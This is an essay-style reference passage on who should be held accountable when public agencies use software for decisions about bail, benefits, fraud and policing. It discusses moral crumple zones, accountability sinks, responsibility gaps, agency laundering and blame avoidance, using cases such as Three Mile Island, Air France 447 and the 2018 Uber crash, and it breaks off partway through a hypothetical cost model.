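# Accountable Humans and Blame in Automated Public Decisions

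## What it means to hold someone accountable for an automated decision

Public bodies use software to make or prepare decisions about individual people. Courts consult risk scores when they set bail, welfare offices check claims with eligibility software, agencies match databases to find debts and suspected fraud, and police forces use crime forecasts to decide where to send officers. Most of these bodies keep an overseer in the process, a person who reads the system's output, signs it or can depart from it. An override is an overseer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

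An overseer might catch the system's errors, explain the decision to the person it affects, or just take the blame when something goes wrong. Someone can take the blame without being any good at catching errors. Distinguishing these jobs requires a clear idea of what accountability is and what happens to it when a program makes part of the decision.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

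People often use "accountable" as general praise for an official who is open, fair or efficient. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and gave it a narrower meaning. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

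Suppose a city's benefit office refuses a woman's claim for housing support because a program compared her claim with payroll records, mistook a one-off payment for a monthly wage and put her over the income limit. A caseworker signed the refusal letter. The woman appeals to a tribunal, where the office has to explain which income it counted and why. The tribunal's members ask how the program treats irregular payments, find the refusal wrong and order the office to pay. This process is accountability in Bovens's sense. If the office had only published a description of its program on a website, that would have been transparency, which helps a forum such as the tribunal do its work but does not oblige anyone to answer to it. If the office had consulted claimants before it bought the program, that would have been participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

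This relationship includes answerability, which means explaining and justifying a decision, and sanction, which means facing consequences such as dismissal, prosecution, damages or the loss of an election. The office answers for a decision when it explains its reasoning to the tribunal. Having to pay damages would be a sanction, as would a manager losing her job over the program.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanction. Bovens thinks it does, because if nothing could follow from the forum's judgement, the actor is merely volunteering information. The possibility is enough, even if the forum never acts on it. He still prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries often secure redress though they cannot formally punish anyone, and partly because forums sometimes approve of what they hear. Consequences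 can also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

The prospect of consequences also works in advance. Bovens points out that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their policies. A caseworker who expects a tribunal to question her has a reason to check the payroll record before she signs. But she may also decide it is safest to sign whatever the program produced, because she can then say that she followed it. The protection from blame that an official gets by pointing to a recommendation is called cover, and it discourages careful checking.

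The forum must also decide whom to call. Many people contribute to what a public organisation does, and outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. The tribunal can treat the benefit office as a single body. A city council can call the head of the office, who answers for everyone below. A forum could in theory pick any employee and hold them responsible for the whole organisation's conduct, which Bovens regards as morally doubtful except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest when punishment is at stake, because it stops officials from hiding behind the organisation and spares the person at the top from taking all the blame.

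Judging individual responsibility becomes much harder once a program has done part of the work. The caseworker signed the refusal, but a programmer wrote the rule that misread the payment, a manager chose the supplier, and someone else set the number of cases each caseworker must clear in a day. Nobody can dismiss or cross-examine the program. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bovens's account to algorithms in the public sector and concluded that responsibility stays with human actors: the firms that build the systems, the public bodies that buy them and the officials who use them. This conclusion does not determine which of them is responsible for a particular decision.

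### Who decides when software is involved

How hard it is to find the right person to hold accountable depends on how the agency has divided the work. Three arrangements cover most cases, and the agency could handle the housing claim under any of them.

In the simplest arrangement, the system decides alone. The program compares the records and sends the refusal, and no one in the office sees the claim unless the woman complains. A tribunal has no individual decision-maker to question, so it must turn to the office as a whole or to its head. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Busuioc observes that full automation is less common in the public sector, where algorithms mostly inform a human who decides.

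In the next arrangement, the system recommends and a person signs. The refusal appears on the caseworker's screen as a draft, which she can approve or override. Whether she is a real check on the system depends on details that the letter does not show. She is one if she has the payroll record, time to read it and the authority to reverse the draft. If she has a minute for each claim, cannot see which payment the program counted, or needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, she is a nominal overseer, someone who formally decides but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

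In the last arrangement, the caseworker reads the file and writes the decision and the reasons herself, but a program also shows her a score, which might indicate that claims of this type carry a high risk of overpayment. Often the program doesn't recommend a decision she could override, so she has to judge how much weight to give the score. She can explain her own reasoning to the tribunal, but perhaps not the score, and she may not know how much it influenced her.

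The last two arrangements look identical to the claimant, since both produce a letter with an official's name on it. For that reason, Busuioc argues that in mixed decisions a forum has to examine both how the system arrived at its output and what part that output played in the human's decision. A tribunal that asks only the caseworker will at best learn what part the output played.

### The moral crumple zone

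When an automated system fails, its nominal overseer has her name on a decision that she could hardly have changed. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes what can happen to her. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. In Elish's definition, responsibility is "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system's behaviour.

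Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because a worker had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

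Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline that blamed human error. The presidential commission on the accident also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects to an account that stops with them. The control room gave them no direct reading of the water level they needed, the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and workers cut corners when testing valves because managers had told them to. The commission described systemic problems too, but the popular account still blamed the operators.

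Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protections against pilot error. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle soon became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The design of the controls also kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing. French investigators listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, along with the crew's responses, but American news reports emphasized the pilots' role.

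Elish argues that this was more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules themselves led to blaming the pilots. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the human a specified time to take over. By that standard the Air France autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the crew could have failed. American aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

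In May 2026, after Elish wrote about the Air France crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company the maximum, 225,000 euros. The judges reversed a 2023 acquittal and reasoned that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known sensor icing and poor pilot training, as Airways reported in *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Blame placed on an operator in the first weeks may therefore shift later, although here the conviction came 17 years after the crash. Elish was writing about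 public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside.

She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who ran it largely escaped blame, which Elish attributes to the harm coming to light slowly. By the time the press took an interest, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could also detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain. She predicts that moral crumple zones form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A faulty benefits program, however, may refuse thousands of claims over several years with no single dramatic event. By Elish's criteria, such a failure resembles the Therac-25 more than an air crash, so caseworkers may not be blamed as pilots have been.

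### The safety driver in the Uber test car

Elish's article opens with an accident whose legal aftermath had barely begun when she wrote it. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

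The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to rely on the driver in that situation rather than brake hard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

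The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against inattention contributed. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely reviewed the camera footage of its drivers.

Uber faced no criminal charge. Sheila Polk (2019), a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the file back for a further decision on charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years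 of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyer told the judge a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had left her alone in the car, and that the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

Uber did face consequences in Bovens's sense. Arizona's governor barred it from continuing its tests in the state, and FreightWaves, in *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, mentions a reported settlement with Herzberg's family. Another developer has since bought the self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. But the only person convicted of a crime was the one in the driver's seat.

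Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she had, and the evidence is mixed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control. Investigators found from her phone records that she was streaming a television show; her lawyers said that the show was playing on another phone and that she was reading work messages. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of the complacency that automation produces. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a moral crumple zone because people who are not in active control lose awareness of what is going on, and so make poor backups. Vasquez monitored the car badly, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. Both seem blameworthy on these facts, and only she faced criminal charges.

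### When blame lands on nobody

The opposite failure is also possible, where nobody can be held responsible for a decision. Dan Davies, a writer and former investment bank analyst, introduced the term accountability sink for this kind of arrangement in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A rule book or a computer system can work this way. The woman with the refused housing claim might phone the office and hear from the caseworker that the program found her over the limit. The manager says the office only applies the criteria, and the supplier says the office chose them. All of this may be true, but she still has no one who can give her reasons or change the result. The office never learns that its program misreads one-off payments, because her complaint reaches nobody who could fix the error.

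People in a moral crumple zone face sanctions for failures they had little control over, while people in an accountability sink may have plenty of control without having to explain themselves or face sanctions. Davies uses the idea of a sink to describe how organisations work. A responsibility gap, the philosophers' term for a harm by an automated system for which no human can fairly be held responsible, is instead a claim about what people deserve. An overseer can be part of a crumple zone or a sink. A caseworker who points to the program when a claimant complains helps to create a sink, but if the failure then becomes a scandal, the agency may point to her signature and blame her.

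This makes the overseer's post harder to explain. Correcting errors would be a good reason to keep her, but research on judges and caseworkers suggests that overseers often add little accuracy. Answering for decisions would be another, but a nominal overseer doesn't know enough about them to justify them. Her signature would still identify her to the public, the courts and her superiors. If she doesn't improve decisions, does her post exist because people need someone to blame?

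## Whether an automated decision needs a person who can be blamed

Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone can deserve blame for harm that an automated system causes. If every benefits decision requires someone who could deserve blame for it, an agency has a reason to keep a human overseer even if she never catches an error. If no such person is required, or if the agency as a whole can deserve the blame, there has to be another reason to keep her.

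Much of the debate concerns robots, driverless cars and weapons, so it helps to test the arguments on an ordinary administrative case. Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to look for fraud. The program gives a high score to a man whose bank account received several undeclared payments. His brother was repaying a loan, and the man was entitled to all his benefits. A caseworker sees the score and a draft letter accusing him of fraud, and she signs the letter after twenty seconds. Her manager expects her to work at that speed, and her screen doesn't show the bank records. The agency stops the man's benefits, he falls behind on his rent, and months later a tribunal clears him.

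### Systems that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, as he defines it, a person must know the facts surrounding her action, decide freely and have other options. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

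Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lifts to do that. If the system uses a neural network, its programmers can't read its rules, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights. They can discover its behaviour only by testing it. A system that keeps learning while in use has to try things out, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to bear responsibility for everything they do. He considers it unrealistic to stop using them, so he thinks society has to find a new way of dealing with this gap in responsibility.

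In a footnote, Matthias considers having a person check each output and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He replies that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. He adds that supervision also fails when a machine has information that its operator lacks, or works too fast for her to follow. The caseworker is in much the same position. She can't see the bank records, and the agency bought the program because it couldn't pay people to read every file. By Matthias's test, she had no real control over the finding, even though she signed the letter.

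Matthias's argument applies to systems that learn, and many systems in public administration don't. If a programmer wrote a fixed rule that counts every undeclared payment as income, Matthias would hold the programmer responsible for the error, and someone can find the rule and correct it.

Even for systems that do learn, Matthias weakens his case by allowing that a manufacturer might bear responsibility for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The same reasoning applies to the agency, where anyone could predict that the program would misjudge somebody, even if nobody could predict that it would misjudge this particular man. Matthias replies that a statistical forecast is no guarantee against a particular error and so doesn't settle who is responsible for it. That seems right about the error itself, but it doesn't excuse an agency that knew errors would come and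 still allowed only twenty seconds to catch them.

### The wish to punish somebody

Matthias mostly treats responsibility as one thing, but in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher separates paying for harm from deserving punishment for it. He thinks payment is the easier problem, because the law can make a company pay even if it was not at fault, or a social insurance fund can compensate victims. Punishment is harder because, on the retributive view, people should be punished only if they deserve it, and in proportion to their wrongdoing.

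John Danaher argues that robots will create a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit to punish. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will blame the robots or their makers. Robots can't deserve punishment because they lack the necessary mental and moral capacities, and often their makers won't deserve it either.

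Danaher bases the claim about what people want on psychology, citing experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish in proportion to blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. The claim about makers depends on Danaher's demanding standard of guilt, under which a person deserves retributive blame only if she intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary negligence isn't enough. The makers of a learning system may never have foreseen what it did, and when a large team built it, each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the harm.

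Danaher worries, among other things, that people will satisfy the wish to punish by scapegoating, and he doesn't conclude that somebody ought to be found to blame. The fraud case shows how easily scapegoating could happen. The man who lost his benefits doesn't know who built the program, but he has a letter with the caseworker's name on it. His anger is reasonable, but it could still make her a moral crumple zone.

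A strict believer in retribution can reply that nothing has gone wrong if nobody deserves punishment and nobody receives it. Danaher accepts this but says the problem is the mismatch between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire for retribution itself, using a debunking argument that explains where retributive intuitions come from in a way that undermines their authority. But people may keep an intuition after it has been debunked, just as they keep seeing an optical illusion after measuring the lines.

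The retribution gap could therefore explain why agencies keep a person on the file, though it would not give them a good reason to do so. This explanation needs empirical testing, because Danaher's evidence concerns punishment in general, and people may not react to a wrongly stopped benefit as they do to an injury or a death.

### Why sceptics doubt the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides respondents to these arguments into those who deny that gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who accept them and worry. Daniel Tigard denies them in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Tigard as arguing that either someone can trace the harm back to a responsible human, in which case there is no gap, or nobody can, in which case no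 one is a fitting target and the demand for one is misplaced.

This argument works well against the demand for blame, but less well against the other things the man might want. Even if nobody at the agency deserves blame for the finding, he could still reasonably ask why the agency accused him, and he could still ask for his money. If nobody answers him, something is missing, whether or not philosophers call it a gap.

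Other sceptics argue that there is usually somebody to blame. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer hold that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The abstract places Peter Königs, whose 2022 paper on responsibility gaps has "What is the problem?" in its title, close to this view. A person is negligent when she fails to take reasonable care, and reckless when she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Neither standard requires her to have predicted the particular error.

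Applying these standards to the fraud finding means looking at what people did before the caseworker opened the file. The supplier may have known that the program couldn't tell a loan repayment from wages and said nothing. The official who bought it may never have asked how often it flagged innocent people. The manager set the pace and approved a screen that didn't show bank records. If tribunals had already overturned many similar findings, the manager's failure to change anything begins to look reckless. The caseworker's fault depends on her options. If she could have opened the records with one click and ignored them because it was late on a Friday, she was negligent. If she had no such option and had already complained about the pace, it is hard to see what more she owed the man, short of refusing to sign.

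In some cases, a finding will still be wrong without anyone at the agency being to blame. Suppose the agency had tested the program, published its error rate and given the caseworker half an hour with the full records, but the bank had mislabelled the repayments as wages. The finding would be wrong, though nobody at the agency had been careless. This could happen just as easily if an official had worked through the file on paper, so automation doesn't explain why nobody is to blame.

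The sceptics seem largely right about public agencies, where people choose, buy and configure the systems and can see decisions overturned on appeal. But Danaher's point about proportion still stands. Five slightly careless people may together cause a family to lose its home, and no one's share of the fault will match the loss. This is again Bovens's problem of many hands, and until someone investigates, the caseworker is the easiest person to identify.

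### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

In his 2022 paper, Danaher takes a different view from his earlier one and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which obligations or values conflict and any decision sacrifices something that still matters. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients. Whichever she saves, she may keep feeling that she failed the other, whose relatives may blame her although she did nothing wrong.

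Danaher describes several ways people cope with tragic choices. Some persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, and others make the decision and live with the guilt. They can also hand the decision to someone else, who may then suffer instead. He gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising material so that other people don't have to. He assumes that a machine feels no such distress, so letting it decide, and accepting that nobody is responsible for the result, would spare everyone guilt and undeserved blame.

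He applies the argument only when the choice is tragic, people have good grounds to trust the system, and there has been open discussion of whether the choice really is tragic. The fraud finding does not meet the first condition. Whether the man hid income is a question of fact that the bank records would have answered, and reading them is not a burden anyone needs to be protected from.

The agency faces something closer to a tragic choice when it sets the score that triggers an accusation. A lower threshold catches more fraud but leads to more accusations against innocent people. Danaher's argument might justify sparing the caseworker that choice, but it less clearly justifies sparing the people who set the threshold. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Danaher discusses, imagines hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget, and he holds that they remain as responsible for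 the allocation as if they had made it themselves.

Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who quarrel over a field and ask an arbitrator to divide it. Their decision to use an arbitrator can be blameless even if the division is open to criticism, and the purpose of having an arbitrator is to separate the two. Unlike the farmers, the man accused of fraud never agreed to the process, and he can't contest the accusation unless someone tells him what the program relied on. Danaher also suggests that designers might sometimes prefer a system that hides how it weighs competing values, since this reduces the burden of the choice. In a benefits case, a tribunal would then lack the explanation it needs.

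If Danaher is right about even a narrow class of decisions, an agency that keeps an overseer only to carry the burden of those decisions is harming her for no good reason, and his argument would favour removing her.

### Control as a condition of blame

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked how a system must be designed for humans to have meaningful control over it, rather than who deserves blame after an accident. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends.

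A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Suppose the man had written "loan repayment" on his form but the program could not take this into account. His score would have been the same without the explanation, so the program would have failed to track a reason that any fair official would consider decisive.

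Later work that Baum and colleagues draw on distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A driverless car might brake and merge perfectly while ignoring its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A fraud program might respond very precisely to undeclared payments while working against the purpose of the benefit, which is to support people who qualify for it. The framework leaves open whose reasons should count, and a finance ministry and a claimants' association would probably give different answers.

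The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The caseworker doesn't meet this condition, because she doesn't know how the program produces its scores or how often it is wrong, and she can't change either. So a nominal overseer like her doesn't deserve blame for the system's errors, even if the procedure clearly names her as the decision-maker. If no one else meets the condition, the agency shouldn't have been using the program.

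She did control whether she signed the letter. If the letter stated that an official had reviewed the file, she knew this was untrue when she signed it. She may deserve some blame for that, and less if she would have lost her job by refusing. But this is blame for a false statement, and it is much less than blame for the man's lost benefits would be. The manager who designed a procedure that required her to make the false statement hundreds of times a day deserves more blame.

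An agency could try to meet the tracing condition just by sending the caseworker on a course. She would then understand the program but still have only twenty seconds. Baum and colleagues insist that formally assigning someone a role differs from giving her the conditions to carry it out. Their own proposal concerns AI agents that take many small actions in sequence, such as an assistant that answers a researcher's email. Checking each action would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that the person in charge do most of the work before the agent starts, by setting out rules, values and conditions for referral to a human, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

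In return, she takes on what they call strict moral answerability. If the agent causes harm, she owes an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions, but this does not assume that she deserves punishment. They also list the points at which such an arrangement can fail, and these apply easily to the fraud program. The agency's rules might not cover loans between relatives. The rules might cover such loans, but the supplier might encode the rules badly. The program might depart from rules that were properly encoded. Or nobody might review the overturned findings and revise the rules. Each of these failures traces back to different people, none of whom is the caseworker.

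Baum and colleagues' running example is a person whose agent handles her own correspondence, so she has some interest in setting it up well. The head of a welfare agency doesn't lose her own rent money when the program makes a mistake. An explanation from someone with nothing at stake could turn into a form letter. They acknowledge a related danger, that people who set rules in advance may have only an illusion of control.

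### Hiding behind a system

In a public agency, somebody may be concealing the responsibility that Matthias and Danaher worry is missing. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) illustrate this with a hypothetical university department head who wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. He appoints a committee of people he knows share his opinion. When the subject disappears, he tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided.

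They call this agency laundering and define it by five conditions. An actor has moral responsibility for some matter. The actor gives another person, body or process a causal part in it, and suggests that this other person, body or process has some reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures the actor's own part in the outcome, so the actor fails to give a proper account of events for which it is responsible. The final condition matters most, because it separates laundering from honest delegation. A head of department who appoints a committee because he believes in democratic decisions can give a proper account by truthfully saying so.

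Rubel and colleagues' main public example is the Houston school district, which used EVAAS, a statistical system based on pupils' test scores, in decisions to dismiss teachers. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that pupils' progress is not the same as a given teacher's contribution to it. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on pupils' scores. Nobody could check one teacher's result without recalculating everyone's, which was very costly. So the district told teachers that they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, when this was probably untrue of many of them.

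The welfare agency might launder its agency in the same way by telling the man that an impartial program had found fraud. It could also do so through the caseworker, since Rubel and colleagues point out that humans placed in a system can obscure responsibility as effectively as the technology. If the agency says that a trained official reviews every finding, it implies that someone checked the man's file and shifts attention from the pace and the screen to her. Appealing to the responsibility gap can also divert attention. A company that says nobody could have predicted what its learning system would do may be telling the truth about one output while hiding its decision to sell an untested product.

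Rubel and colleagues use the Wisconsin case of a man named Loomis to show that courts can avoid laundering. The judge who sentenced him had seen his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. The court also forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the scores to carry warnings. Rubel and colleagues think this leaves responsibility clearly with the judge.

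Requiring officials to give their own reasons may leave the decision with them only formally. As the paper notes, a judge could reach a conclusion because of the score and then supply other reasons for it. A welfare agency could add a box where the caseworker must type her own reason for each finding, but with twenty seconds per file she would paste in the same sentence every time.

The laundering argument also depends on somebody being responsible in the first place, so it can't show that responsibility gaps never occur. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps occur, and whether people can launder their agency without meaning to. Some managers may sincerely believe that their staff check the findings. That would affect how much blame the managers deserve, but the man would still have no explanation.

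### Whether an institution can take the person's place

If the caseworker is a poor person to blame, perhaps the agency could be blamed instead. Danaher cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes between having no one to give a public account of a harm, no one to pay for it, and no one to blame morally. An institution can fill some of these roles much better than others.

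The agency can usually explain a decision better than a caseworker can, provided it has kept the records. It holds the contract, the test results and the record of appeals, and it can require the supplier to answer questions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that when responsibility disappears in an organisation that uses AI, the cause is how people designed the technology and the institution. They warn that the belief that AI can't be made accountable may be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it will buy systems that leave no usable records.

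Some philosophers doubt that a group can be responsible apart from its members. Rubel and colleagues think it plausible that a group can, since groups can have reasons for what they do and others can ask for those reasons. If they are wrong, the responsibility belongs to individual members, who still owe an explanation. Either way, the man can put his question to the agency.

Payment is simpler still, because the agency can return the man's benefits and cover his losses without anyone proving that an official was at fault. The agency also has far more money than the caseworker. Danaher suggests that a social insurance fund could also pay, but payment from the agency's own budget seems preferable because its managers would then notice what their errors cost.

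Censure is the difficult part of replacing an accountable person with an institution. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability in a bureaucracy depends on people who respond to penalties. Officials care about their rank, income and freedom, so the prospect of losing them influences what they do. An agency has no such feelings, and if a court fines it, taxpayers pay. Danaher observes that people are generally dissatisfied when only a company is punished, and that after the 2008 financial crisis many wanted individual bankers punished. So an institution probably can't replace people entirely.

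The person who faces censure need not be the one who signs the letters. Schmitz and Bryson draw on Max Weber's model of bureaucracy, in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in exchange bear little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility passes up through their superiors to elected politicians. On this model, an agency that blames a caseworker for keeping to the pace it set violates that arrangement. The model requires humans at every level of the chain of command, but not one for every file.

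The head of the agency is a more plausible candidate. She can change the pace, the screen and the supplier, and she can find out how often tribunals overturn the findings. Danaher's 2016 paper considers a similar idea for companies that build robots, borrowed from the military rule that commanders answer for their troops. If the rule is public in advance, he says, senior managers will have reason to be careful and will be fairer targets if something goes wrong. He also warns of the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission condemned to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Punishing an agency head for errors she had no means of discovering would be unjust in the same way as blaming the caseworker. In most agencies, however, the head can get the appeal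 results by asking for them.

Someone still has to explain the man's own file, and the head of an agency can't discuss thousands of cases from memory. An official could open the records and work out what happened after he complains. With an afternoon to do it, she would be far more useful than a colleague who spends twenty seconds on every case. But some people never complain, perhaps because they don't understand the letter or are too busy finding somewhere to live. Schmitz and Bryson would also require that officials who work with an AI system be able to verify that it functions correctly, which means checking some findings that nobody has challenged. These are good reasons to employ people with time to read files, but they concern mistakes and explanations rather than blame.

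An agency could therefore drop the caseworker's twenty-second signature and still have people who answer for the decision, pay compensation and face censure. Its senior managers would have to accept more of the censure, some of which now falls on the caseworker whose name is on the decision to end the man's benefits.

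## When it pays an agency to keep an overseer who adds no accuracy

The senior managers who would face more censure without the caseworker's signature often decide whether to keep her post, so they have a reason to keep it even if she never catches an error. Political scientists call this kind of motive blame avoidance and have studied it for forty years.

### Why officials fear blame more than they value credit

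The American political scientist Kent Weaver gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A minister who raises a benefit slightly for a million people but cuts it for a few thousand may get little thanks from the million, while the few thousand remember the loss at the next election. Politicians therefore look for scapegoats, keep awkward topics off the agenda and pass decisions to others. They may even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

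Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later described how this works. Congress handed the closure of military bases to commissions, whose lists took effect unless Congress voted to reject them. Several European countries passed pension formulas that automatically cut benefits or raise the retirement age as people live longer. Politicians who want such changes can get them with what Weaver calls "clean hands". This protection is limited because politicians can also switch a formula off. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts before elections.

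Software that decides benefits claims can protect an agency's leaders from blame in the same way as a pension formula. An agency that wants to avoid blame could therefore automate completely and blame the software, or keep an overseer and blame her. Weaver's theory of blame avoidance alone doesn't predict which it will choose.

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, separate what officials do before a failure from what they do after it. Beforehand, officials can reduce the chance that anything attracts blame, or delegate the decision so that somebody else stands closer to it. Officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous prisoners, for example, often rely on expert commissions to back up decisions for which they remain politically responsible. Delegation usually has to be in place early, because an arrangement set up during a scandal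 lacks credibility. This could explain why an agency would pay an overseer through years in which nothing goes wrong.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* extends the idea from politicians to public organisations. He finds blame avoidance in what organisations tell the public, how they divide up work and their standard procedures. An agency with a fraud program could use all three by creating an overseer's post, requiring her signature and telling the public about her. Hood doesn't think the effects are always bad, because blaming can help establish who was responsible. A signature would do that if the overseer had made the decision herself.

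Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on how public services were performing, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. The officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. An agency head gains little from a program that works well and could lose her career over one that fails.

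### A model of the agency's choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its figures are hypothetical. Suppose a welfare agency's program produces 10,000 findings a year and one overseer reviews them all. She has about ten minutes for each, but her screen doesn't show the bank records, so she can't tell a wrong finding from a right one. Now and then she overrides a correct finding and makes things worse. The agency could abolish her post and let the program decide alone. It gains by keeping her if

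p·s·L > w + N·d·h

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | yearly chance of a public failure | to be found |
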